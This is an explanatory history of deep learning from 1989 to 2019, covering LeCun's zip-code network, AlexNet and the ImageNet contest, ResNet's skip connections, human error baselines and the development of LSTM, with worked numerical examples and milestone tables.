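# Milestones in deep learning and game-playing AI, 1989 to 2019, and what timelines of them show about progress

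## What happened in AI between 1989 and 2019, and which ideas does the story need?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples, through many layers of simple calculations, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Between 1989 and 2019 it grew from a way of reading handwritten digits into the leading method for recognising images and speech, translating text and playing difficult games. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains why AI researchers kept returning to chess, checkers, backgammon and Go. Expert play is very complex, but a computer can easily simulate the board and the rules, and the outcome gives a clear measure of success.

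Writers usually tell this history through milestones. A milestone is a system, method, result or public event singled out as important in a history or dataset, and a timeline is a dated list of milestones chosen for some purpose. Most entries draw on the same few ideas.

### Networks and learning

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed function and sends the result to the next layer. One common function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero.

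A staircase light might have a switch at each end and shine when exactly one switch is up. If up is 1 and down is 0, a single unit that compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold cannot reproduce this behaviour, because if each switch alone passes the threshold, both together do too. Three units can reproduce it. The first adds the two inputs. The second adds them and subtracts 1, replacing any negative result with 0. The third takes the first unit's output and subtracts twice the second's. With both switches down the answer is 0, with one up it is 1, and with both up it is 2 − 2 = 0. The first two are called hidden units because they are between the input and the output. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review in *Nature*, describe image networks with 10 to 20 layers and hundreds of millions of weights, but each unit in them does the same kind of arithmetic.

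Nobody can pick hundreds of millions of weights by hand, so training has to set them. Backpropagation is the method that computes how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose the input is 1 and two units in a row multiply it, first by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3. The output is 6, and the right answer is 5. Take half the squared difference as the error, which gives 0.5. The calculation starts at the output, which is 1 too high, and works backwards:

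- The second weight multiplies a 2, so the error rises at a rate of 1 × 2 = 2 as that weight grows.
- Anything that leaves the first unit meets the second weight on its way out, so for the first weight the rate is 1 × 3 = 3.

Both weights should therefore fall, the first by more. Subtracting a twentieth of each rate gives weights of 1.85 and 2.9, which lowers the output to 5.365 and the error to about 0.07. A real network repeats this step over many small batches of examples. The mathematics is the chain rule from school calculus. LeCun and colleagues recount that several groups independently discovered in the 1970s and 1980s that it could be used to train networks with hidden layers.

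In supervised learning, people supply the right answers. They might collect pictures of houses, cars, people and pets and label each one. The network gives every picture a score for each of the four categories, and training raises the score of the correct one. Researchers then measure performance on a test set, a group of pictures the network has not seen, because a program that had only memorised its training pictures would get a perfect score on them.

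Reinforcement learning doesn't use labels. The program acts and then receives a number, called the reward, that indicates how well it did. For example, a program in a maze might turn left, right and left again, reach the exit and receive a reward of 1. The reward doesn't show which turns were good; the second may have been a mistake that the third corrected. Tesauro calls this the problem of temporal credit assignment, and in 1995 gave it as one reason reinforcement learning had had few practical successes. Games suit the method because every game ends in a clear reward. They also allow self-play, in which a program trains against itself or its earlier versions and so never runs out of opponents. Reinforcement learning combines easily with neural networks because backpropagation needs only some measure of error, which rewards can provide.

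Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe any deep-learning system by four components: the design of the network, the data, the objective that measures performance, and the rule that updates the weights. All four can be inspected, but they write that practitioners still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error. This helps explain why the field's history consists mostly of experiments and contests, with few theorems.

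### Positions, game trees and scores

A chess program uses an evaluation function to judge positions in which nobody has yet won. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed a formula that turns a position into a number. The simplest version, which Cafiero (2026) presents to students in *Chess*, counts only material: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. If White has a queen and three pawns against two rooks and a pawn, the score is 12 to 11, a slight edge for White. The count leaves out factors such as an exposed king, an undefended piece or a rook with nowhere to go, and much of the work on chess programs went into adding them.

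The other half of a traditional game program looks ahead. From the current position, it builds a tree of every legal move, every reply, and every answer to each reply. Say material is level and White has two candidate moves. One captures a pawn, for a score of +1, but lets Black take the queen, which lowers the score to −8. The other captures nothing and keeps material level whatever Black replies. A program that looked only at its own move would take the pawn. One that also assumes Black's best reply scores the moves −8 and 0, and chooses the second. Programmers call this rule minimax.

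The number of move sequences grows very fast with search depth. Tesauro quotes 30 to 40 legal moves for a typical chess position, against 8 to 10 in checkers. At 35 moves a turn, there are 1,225 sequences of one move and one reply, about 1.5 million of two moves by each player, and about 1.8 billion of three moves by each. No computer can follow the tree from the opening to checkmate, so the program stops at some depth and applies the evaluation function there. The stopping point matters because, as Shannon saw, a count in the middle of an exchange of captures can mislead badly. Game programs differ mainly in how good the evaluation is, where it comes from and how much of the tree they can search.

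Outside games there are no wins or losses, so researchers compare programs on benchmarks, each of which is a fixed task, dataset and score shared by everyone. The best result known at a given date is the state of the art. The most important benchmark for this period is the yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Geoffrey Hinton's lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* describe the 2012 contest, which had 1.2 million training images and 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses for each picture. The top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among the five guesses. LeCun and colleagues print one network's ranking for a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog. The network ranked Samoyed first, followed by papillon, Pomeranian, Arctic fox, Eskimo dog and white wolf. This counts as a success, and the same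 ranking would also have succeeded for a photograph of an Arctic fox, but not for one of a white wolf, because that label was sixth. In 2012 the winning network had a top-5 error of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the best rival from another group. These figures measure performance on 1,000 particular categories with five guesses, which is a narrower task than recognising images in general.

### Thirty years in outline

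For much of the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks were out of favour. *Deep Nets* (2018), a review of their record in computer vision, identifies three waves of enthusiasm, in the 1950s and 1960s, the 1980s and 1990s, and from the 2000s onwards. The second wave faded as support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest gap they can find, became popular. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, such non-neural methods dominated many practical applications around 2000, although networks still did better in certain domains. One reason for scepticism was that backpropagation, according to Hinton's slides, did not seem to make good use of several hidden layers and worked poorly in recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech. Many researchers also expected training to get stuck at mediocre weights that no small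 change could improve, though LeCun and colleagues say this rarely happens in large networks. Some networks were nevertheless in daily use, and by the late 1990s one system was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States.

Interest revived around 2006, when a group of researchers found new ways to prepare networks with many layers for training. Graphics processors, chips developed for video games, then made training 10 to 20 times faster, and by 2012 deep networks were handling speech on Android phones. The ImageNet result of the same year won over computer vision researchers. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning for AI* that the field rapidly gave up its hand-engineered methods, and LeCun told Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth* that experimental results had convinced people where theorems had not. In his slides, Hinton attributes the earlier failures to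 datasets thousands of times too small, computers millions of times too slow, poor starting weights and the wrong function inside the units. Much of this account comes from the researchers whose approach won, and Schmidhuber disputes part of it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that the mainstream had largely forsaken convolutional networks, the type that suits images, until 2012. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber calls this misleading and points to a traffic-sign contest in 2011, in which such a network did twice as well as humans. One contest is weak evidence of what the mainstream believed, but it does show that the first striking success came before 2012. After 2012, networks spread from images and speech to translation, text and games, and by 2019 they were the dominant approach in all of them.

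### Eighteen landmarks

The table sorts the main landmarks into four kinds. A method is a reusable way of building or training programs. A result is what one system achieved. A public event is a contest in front of an audience, and a dataset is a collection of examples that others use to train or test their programs.

| Year | Landmark | Kind | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | LeCun's digit reader | Result | A neural network reads handwritten digits from US zip codes |
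| 1992 | TD-Gammon | Result | A backgammon program comes close to the best human players after self-play |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Public event | IBM's chess computer beats the world champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 1997 | LSTM (long short-term memory) | Method | A network design that can retain information over long sequences |
| 2006 | Deep belief networks | Method | A way to train networks with many layers, one layer at a time |
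| 2009 | ImageNet | Dataset | Millions of labelled photographs |
| 2011 | Watson | Public event | IBM's question-answering system beats two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Result | A neural network wins the ImageNet contest by a wide margin |
| 2013 | DQN (deep Q-network) | Result | A program from the London company DeepMind learns Atari video games from the screen |
| 2014 | Generative adversarial networks | Method | A way to train networks to produce realistic new images |
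| 2015 | ResNet | Method | A design for image networks with more than a hundred layers |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Public event | DeepMind's program beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players |
| 2017 | Transformer | Method | A network design for text that most later language models adopted |
| 2017 | AlphaZero | Result | One DeepMind program masters chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play |
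| 2018 | BERT | Result | Google's language network sets records on a range of language benchmarks |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Result | A network from the company OpenAI writes coherent paragraphs of English |
| 2019 | AlphaStar | Result | DeepMind's program reaches the top league of the strategy game *StarCraft II* |
| 2019 | OpenAI Five | Public event | OpenAI's team of programs beats the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* |

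Some of these labels are debatable. AlphaGo was both a method and a televised match, and DQN could be called a method or a result. The distinction still matters because a date means something different for each kind of entry. LSTM and Watson's win each take up one row, but anyone could use LSTM years after its publication, whereas Watson's win was a televised contest between one system and two opponents under one show's rules. A dataset has no effect until someone trains a model on it, and AlexNet came three years after ImageNet.

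The dates of public milestones also depend heavily on the conditions used to define them. IBM's *Deep Blue* carefully describes the machine as the first to defeat a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. The machine had already won a game against Kasparov in February 1996, but it lost that match 4–2. Counting games instead of matches would move the milestone back a year.

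The table is a selection, and other timelines include different milestones. Aalto University's *Milestones and AI Cycles*, a course page, lists three "benchmark milestones", Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo, all of them victories over famous humans. Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)* has twelve entries from 1943 to 2022, but omits LSTM and AlexNet and puts Watson's quiz-show win under 2013, two years late. The table above also leans towards contests, since eight of its eighteen landmarks are game-playing programs, counting *Jeopardy!* as a game. It leaves out support vector machines, which dominated much of the field for a decade, and speech recognition, where deep networks were already used in people's phones in the year of AlexNet's win.

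## How did neural networks learn to recognise images, from 1989 to AlexNet and ResNet?

A neural network in which every unit has its own weight for every pixel works poorly on photographs. A colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, so a single unit would need that many weights. If the unit learned to detect an ear in the top left corner, its weights would be useless for detecting one in the bottom right. Convolutional networks avoid both problems by applying one small set of weights across the whole image.

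### Convolution on a small grid

Suppose a five-by-five-pixel image contains a short vertical stroke. The network has one filter, a two-by-two square of weights.

```
image          filter      feature map     after pooling
0 0 1 0 0      -1  1       0 2 0 0         2 0
0 0 1 0 0      -1  1       0 2 0 0         1 0
0 0 1 0 0                  0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0                  0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

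To fill in the feature map, the network places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the four products. The sum there is 0. One step to the right, both weights of 1 lie on the stroke, so the sum is 2. The next step gives −2, which the units change to 0, as they do with every negative sum. Repeating this along every row produces a map of where the image has the left edge of a bright stroke.

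Each of the 16 numbers in the map is the output of a separate unit, but all 16 units share the same four weights. Without sharing, they would need 64 weights. Sharing also helps training, because backpropagation adds up the corrections from all 16 positions, so an edge at one position improves the detector at all of them. The filters start as random numbers and training adjusts them to reduce the error, so nobody designs them by hand.

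Pooling then shrinks the map, here by keeping only the largest number in each block of four. Moving the stroke one pixel to the left changes the feature map but not the pooled grid, while moving it one pixel to the right changes both, so a single round of pooling gives only a little tolerance to movement.

A real layer has many filters, each of which produces a map, and the filters of the next layer run over all of these maps together. A unit in that next layer can combine a left edge from one map with a right edge from another to detect a whole stroke. Later layers can detect corners, loops and eventually digits or faces. Each unit in a later layer also covers more of the image. In the example, one pooled number summarises a patch three pixels square, and a second filter of four weights would span the whole picture.

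### Zip codes and cheques

LeCun, Boser and colleagues trained such a network at AT&T Bell Laboratories and described it in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They took 9,298 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. The task was narrower than reading an envelope because contractors had already found each zip code and separated its digits, which is a hard problem in itself. The team then scaled every digit to 16 by 16 pixels.

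The network's first layer had 12 feature maps, each with its own filter of 25 weights. Because each map reused its filter across the image, the layer's 19,968 connections needed only 1,068 adjustable numbers, and the whole network had 9,760. The network shrank its maps by moving the filters two pixels at a time, without separate pooling layers. A related network that the same group described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989) had pooling layers, which averaged each block of four values.

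After three days of training on a Sun workstation, the network misread 102 of the 2,007 test digits, or 5.0%. The team also tried an ordinary network with slightly more weights and no weight sharing, and it misread 8.1%, so the advantage came from the design and not from having more weights.

An error rate of 5% is still high for sorting mail. A zip code has five digits, so if errors were independent, the network would read only about 77% of codes correctly. The team therefore let the program reject a digit when the network's two highest scores were too close. Rejecting 12.1% of the digits cut the error on the rest to 1%, although the team chose the cut-off using the test digits, which makes the result look better than it is. On the same assumption, the program would accept about half of all zip codes and read 95% of those correctly, leaving the rest for people to read.

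Cheque reading works on the same principle, because a bank can pass doubtful cheques to a clerk. Banks began using a larger descendant of the network in 1996, and by the end of the decade it was reading over 10% of American cheques. Researchers call this family of networks LeNet.

LeCun's group had already built a network that read digits before its 1989 one, so the Guinness World Records title for the 1989 result, *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*, is a little too generous. The 1989 paper compares the two networks. People had laboriously designed the older network's filters by hand, while the new network learned its filters and did slightly better.

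### Why other methods led until about 2010

Most image-recognition programs of the 1990s and 2000s had two parts. People designed the features, such as the number of edges running in each direction in a small patch, and a support vector machine or similar method learned to classify images by those features. Only the classifier needed training, so a few thousand labelled images and an ordinary computer were enough.

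Convolutional networks had to learn both halves, but labelled data and computing power were limited. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced AlexNet, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that datasets of labelled images had until recently held only tens of thousands of images, and that large convolutional networks had required too much computation to be practical on high-resolution images. Many researchers also regarded deep networks as impractical and theoretically inelegant, according to Bao, Lu and Li (2026) in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*.

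The work that revived interest in 2006 addressed a different obstacle, the difficulty of training many layers at once. Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained a "deep belief network" one layer at a time. The first layer learns, without labels, to turn images into features from which it can reconstruct them. Its weights then stay fixed while a second layer learns to do the same with the first layer's features, and so on. Only the last step uses labels, to adjust all the weights together. LeCun's lecture slides *Deep Learning* (2008) present the general method as a stack of encoders, which produce features, and decoders, which rebuild the input from them.

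On a standard set of handwritten digits, Hinton's group reported an error of 1.25%, against 1.4% for a support vector machine. The gain was small, but the result showed that a network with several hidden layers could compete with other methods, and that unlabelled data could provide good starting weights. The method soon became less important, and AlexNet did not use it six years later. Deep belief networks belong in the timeline mainly because they brought researchers back to deep networks.

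Graphics processors perform the same arithmetic on many pixels at once, which is what convolution requires. Also in 2006, Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard at Microsoft used one to run a convolutional network for reading documents up to about four times as fast as on an ordinary processor. By 2011 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA had used graphics processors to speed up training by a factor of 10 to 60. Their networks won a contest in reading handwritten Chinese characters and the traffic-sign contest that year, and in early 2012 a contest in tracing cell boundaries in microscope images of brain tissue. These wins were over other methods, but on narrower tasks than ImageNet's. The traffic-sign contest, for instance, had 43 kinds of sign, all designed to be easy to tell apart.

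### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet supplied a large and varied set of labelled images. Its creators took nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, searched the web for pictures of each and paid online workers to check them. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The yearly contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of these categories, compared with 20 in its best-known predecessor, PASCAL VOC. From 2011 the organisers kept the test labels secret and scored entries on their own server to prevent entrants from tuning their programs to the answers.

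Programs with hand-designed features won in 2010 and 2011, with top-5 errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the network that others later named AlexNet. Five of its eight layers with weights are convolutional, and the first applies 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, to the image. In the other three, every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer, and the last layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network has 650,000 units and 60 million weights. Each convolutional layer holds no more than 1% of the weights, yet Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of them made the results worse.

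A network this large created two difficulties, slow training and overfitting, which means memorising the training images instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. The team used two techniques to speed up training:

- **Rectified linear units.** These units turn negative sums into 0, as in the grid example. Older networks used S-shaped functions, which flatten out for large inputs, and where a function is flat backpropagation hardly changes the weights. In a test on a small network, rectified units reached the same training error six times faster.
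- **Two graphics processors.** Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network. The team put half of the filters on each and let the two exchange results only at certain layers. Training took between five and six days.

Two further techniques reduced overfitting:

- **Data augmentation.** The program cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels out of images 256 pixels wide and mirrored some of them, which gives 2,048 versions of every photograph. It also varied the colours slightly, which alone lowered the error on the first guess by over one percentage point.
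- **Dropout.** During training, the program switched off each unit in two of the last layers with a probability of one half, choosing afresh for every image. No unit could then become useful only in combination with particular others. At test time all the units were active, with their outputs halved to compensate.

Krizhevsky and colleagues report a winning top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry, which came from the University of Tokyo. Other sources give 16.4%. Both figures are correct, but they belong to different entries. ImageNet's official results show that the 16.4% entry used only the contest's training images, while the 15.3% entry also used images from the wider ImageNet collection. The team averaged the predictions of five networks for the 16.4%, and added two more, trained first on the wider collection, for the 15.3%. One network alone had an error of about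 18%. AI Impacts uses both figures, giving 15.3% in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and 16.4% in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. The lower figure is the best entry's error, but 16.4% is fairer for comparing methods because that entry used the same training data as its rivals.

In 2013, a year after AlexNet, the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. But Bao and colleagues, who followed more than 5,000 machine learning researchers over 20 years, found that those who had been successful before AlexNet, or who belonged to established teams, adapted later than others.

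### Which ingredients were new in 2012?

A common explanation of AlexNet's success is the combination of data, computing power and algorithms. Much of the change from the zip-code network to AlexNet was in scale.

| | Zip-code network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | about 165 times |
| Numbers per image | 256 | 150,528 | about 590 times |
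| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million | about 6,100 times |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | about 2 times |

Researchers in 2012 were willing to wait about as long for a network to train as researchers in 1989 were, but faster hardware let them do far more computation in that time.

Most of what AlexNet used already existed. The basic design dated from 1989 and the use of graphics processors from 2006, and the contest's data had been available since 2010. Vinod Nair and Hinton had described rectified linear units in 2010, and Krizhevsky and colleagues themselves call data augmentation the most common remedy for overfitting. Only dropout was new in 2012. The team's main contribution was to combine these techniques at a size nobody had tried in this contest.

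No single ingredient seems to have been enough. The winners of 2010 and 2011 had the same kind of data and still used hand-designed features. Cireşan's group had fast convolutional networks in 2011, but its victories came on narrower tasks. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the AlexNet paper, reports substantial overfitting when either the shifted copies or dropout was left out. The paper's tests show that the finished network needed its parts, but they can't separate the contribution of computing power from that of algorithms, because each made the other more useful. Rectified units are an algorithmic idea, but their main benefit was to save computing time. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, which was practical only because graphics processors were fast. The three-part explanation is therefore broadly right, but it explains why the breakthrough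 came in the early 2010s better than why it came in 2012 exactly.

### ResNet and the problem of depth

After AlexNet, the leading networks grew to between 16 and 30 layers, and simply adding more stopped working. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers. The deeper network's top prediction was wrong for 28.5% of images, compared with 27.9% for the shallower one. Overfitting could not be the reason, since the deeper network also did worse on its training images. In principle it could do at least as well, because 18 of its layers could copy the smaller network and the other 16 could pass their input on unchanged, but training failed to find weights that good.

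He and colleagues made passing the input on the default. In their design, called a residual network or ResNet, a skip connection carries the input x around each block of two or three layers and adds it to what the block computes:

y = F(x) + x

If the number entering a block is 5 and the ideal output is 5.2, a plain block has to learn to produce 5.2, whereas a residual block only has to learn the difference, 0.2. If the ideal is no change, the residual block's weights can shrink to zero. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error on the first guess fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's error hardly changed. The connections in this comparison added no weights, so the improvement must have come from easier training.

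Exactly why skip connections help is less clear. One explanation is that they preserve the error signal during backpropagation. The signal is multiplied by a rate at every block on its way back, and if many of those rates are small, it fades before it reaches the early layers. A skip connection adds 1 to the rate, so part of the signal always gets through directly. The same team developed this analysis in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) and trained a network of 1,001 layers. But in 2015 the team had measured the signals in its plain networks and found that they had not faded, so fading probably does not explain why the plain 34-layer network did badly, and the 2015 paper leaves the cause open.

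The team won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57% by averaging the predictions of six networks of up to 152 layers. The largest needed 11.3 billion operations per image, fewer than the 19.6 billion of VGG-19, a 19-layer network from the year before. Adding layers did not always reduce error, however. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images, a 1,202-layer version fitted its training images almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.9%, compared with 6.4% for a 110-layer version.

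### Did computers overtake humans on ImageNet?

The winning error rate fell by more than 90% in seven years. The figures up to 2014 are for entries that used only the supplied training images.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
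| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

ResNet was the first contest winner to beat the error rate of a trained human, which is about 5% according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The textbook calls ResNet the first network to do so, but He et al. list two earlier results below 5%, of 4.94% and 4.82%.

The human-level line of 5.1% error comes from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set for Russakovsky and colleagues. GoogLeNet's error on the same images was 6.8%. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong. AI Impacts asked five people to try the task informally, and their median error was 19%. The date at which computers reached "human level" therefore depends on which human is the standard. It is 2012 for the median volunteer, about 2013 for the second annotator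 and 2015 for the first.

People and networks also failed on different pictures. Over a third of the first annotator's mistakes came from confusing similar breeds or species (the test included more than 120 kinds of dog), and about a quarter came from not realising that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet did much better on breeds but struggled with colour-filtered photographs and with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem. None of the annotator's mistakes were due to small objects. A lower error rate on this test is therefore weak evidence of better vision in general.

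Some of the remaining errors were due to the dataset. Russakovsky and colleagues judged only 5 of the 1,500 labels, or 0.3%, to be wrong. But each picture has only one official label, even if it shows several objects, and this accounted for about a quarter of GoogLeNet's errors. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels were faulty in ImageNet's validation set, the images researchers use to check their programs. Their figure is higher partly because they counted pictures that fit more than one label. The best programs had top-5 error rates near 2%, so differences between them could easily reflect these problems with the labels.

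The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, it had by then essentially served its purpose as a benchmark. Skip connections are still used in the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, which has one around each of its main components.

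## What problem did LSTM solve, and why did its importance show only years later?

Sentences and recordings vary in length, unlike the fixed-size pictures that networks in the ImageNet contest took in all at once. One part of a sequence can also depend on another much earlier. To continue "The keys on the table" with "are" and not "is", a program has to keep track of the plural "keys". Recurrent networks suit such tasks because they take in a sequence one element at a time and feed their previous output back in at every step. LSTM, short for long short-term memory, is a recurrent network designed to learn dependencies across long gaps.

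### How the error signal fades

The smallest recurrent network has one unit. At each step it multiplies its previous output by a weight, say 0.9, and adds the new input. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the outputs are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A hundred steps later, the first input contributes only 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003, to the output.

Training has the same problem in reverse. Backpropagation treats 100 steps as 100 layers that share the same weights, so the error signal also loses a tenth of its size at each step back. If the first element caused a mistake at the end, the correction for it is only about 0.00003 times as large as the correction for the last element. The network therefore learns from recent inputs and learns almost nothing from distant ones. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. The gradient is the set of rates at which the error changes with each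 weight. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the signal would grow almost 14,000-fold and make training unstable.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. It was worse in networks of the time than the example suggests, because their units used an S-shaped function whose slope is at most 0.25. Each step multiplies the signal by the weight times the slope, so with a weight of 1, less than a millionth of it remains after ten steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) explain in *Long Short-Term Memory* why two obvious remedies fail. Larger weights push the units onto the flat ends of the S, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Larger corrections don't help because they increase the recent and distant shares in the same proportion.

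Their own remedy was a unit for which the weight times the slope is exactly 1. The tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019) derives that such a unit must be linear and hold its value constant from one step to the next. The error signal then returns through 100 steps at full size, since 1 to the power of 100 is 1.

### Inside a memory cell

In a unit that only holds a value, the weight that lets "keys" record a plural would also let "table" overwrite it with a singular. The stored value would also affect the rest of the network at every word, although it matters only at the verb. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore surrounded the unit with gates, units that output a number between 0 and 1 and multiply another signal by it. They called the unit and its gates a memory cell.

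Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, give the equations for a later version, which has a forget gate that the 1997 design lacked. In simpler notation, they are:

```
input gate    i = σ(W₁x + U₁h′ + V₁c′ + b₁)
forget gate   f = σ(W₂x + U₂h′ + V₂c′ + b₂)
candidate     g = tanh(W₃x + U₃h′ + b₃)
memory        c = f·c′ + i·g
output gate   o = σ(W₄x + U₄h′ + V₄c + b₄)
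output        h = o·tanh(c)
```

Here x is the input, h is the output, c is the content of the memory, and a prime marks a value from the previous step. Training sets the weights W, U and V and the constants b. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The candidate is the new value that could enter the memory.

Suppose that one cell represents a plural subject by a positive number and a singular one by a negative number. With the gates rounded to 0 or 1, it might process the sentence like this:

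| Word read | Candidate | Input gate | Forget gate | Memory | Output gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| table | −0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.66 |
| are | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the network reads "table", the closed input gate keeps the singular out of the cell, and the open output gate releases tanh(0.8), or about 0.66, in time to predict "are". The input gate can learn to stay closed while the cell is occupied because the cell's content is included in the sum that controls the gate. After the verb, the forget gate empties the cell.

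In practice, a forget gate never reaches exactly 1. A gate that stays at 0.99 leaves 37% of the stored value after 100 steps, and one that stays at 0.9 leaves 0.003%, as in the simple network. The stored value can still fade, but training can now control when and how fast.

*A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) traces the name "long short-term memory" to an older distinction between two kinds of memory in recurrent networks. The network's weights are its long-term memory, and the passing activity of its units is its short-term memory. The LSTM cell adds an intermediate kind, a short-term memory that lasts longer.

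### The experiments of 1997

All the tests in the 1997 paper used artificial sequences. In one, the first symbol was x or y, a fixed series of other symbols followed, and the network had to end by repeating the first symbol. An older training method solved this in up to 78% of trials with a delay of four steps, but in none with a delay of ten, even after five million training sequences. LSTM solved it in all 18 trials with a delay of 100 steps, after an average of 5,040 sequences. In a harder version with random symbols in between, LSTM needed 30,000 sequences for a delay of 50 steps and 49,000 for a delay of 1,000.

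In another task, each element of a sequence paired a number with a marker, and after at least 1,000 elements the network had to output the sum of the two numbers the markers indicated. A network with 93 weights learned this after about 853,000 training sequences and then got one of 2,560 test sequences wrong. Because a cell that accumulates its inputs might be unusually good at sums, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also tried products, on sequences of about 100 elements. These took longer to learn, and the network got 14 of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

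The pair chose hard tasks because they had found several standard tests too easy. A program could solve those tests faster by guessing all the weights at random than by using the methods the tests were supposed to promote. On one of them, guessing also beat LSTM.

They also listed several weaknesses. One was the staircase light problem from the introduction, with the two switches now far apart in a noisy sequence. Storing only one switch's position doesn't improve the prediction, so training has no first step to build on. LSTM also couldn't reliably distinguish a signal 99 steps ago from one 100 steps ago. They left speech, music and other real data for future work. A reader in 1997 could reasonably have concluded that LSTM solved a real mathematical problem, but had no evidence yet that it would be useful.

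The 1997 design also had a flaw: the cell could add to its memory but not erase it. The experimenters reset the network after every sequence, but in a continuous stream with no marked endings, the stored value can grow until the network breaks down. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) described this problem in *Learning to Forget* and added the forget gate. The original LSTM had failed on continuous versions of earlier tasks, and LSTM with the forget gate solved them easily.

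### From handwriting contests to Google Translate

For most of the next decade, only a few groups worked with LSTM. Handwriting and speech programs relied on hidden Markov models, which treat the data as the product of a chain of unseen states. In 2009, Graves, Liwicki and colleagues wrote in *A Novel Connectionist System for Unconstrained Handwriting Recognition* that most systems still used the same models as decades before.

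One obstacle was that training normally required a label for every step, and in joined-up handwriting nobody can say exactly where one letter ends and the next begins. In 2006 Alex Graves and three colleagues introduced connectionist temporal classification, which removes this requirement. At every step the network outputs a letter or a blank, and the program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Both "a – a b –" and "– a a – – a b b" become "aab". Training raises the combined probability of all the outputs that produce the right word.

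Liwicki, Graves and colleagues used this method in 2007 to recognise 74.0% of the words in whiteboard notes, against 65.4% for a hidden Markov system. Two years later LSTM won several handwriting contests at a conference on document analysis. Graves's *Offline Arabic Handwriting Recognition with Multidimensional Recurrent Neural Networks* describes the Arabic contest, in which programs had to identify handwritten Tunisian place names from a list of 937 towns. The best LSTM network got 93.4% right and the best rival 89.4%. Training the LSTM network took around 19 days, at about three hours for each of 153 passes through the data.

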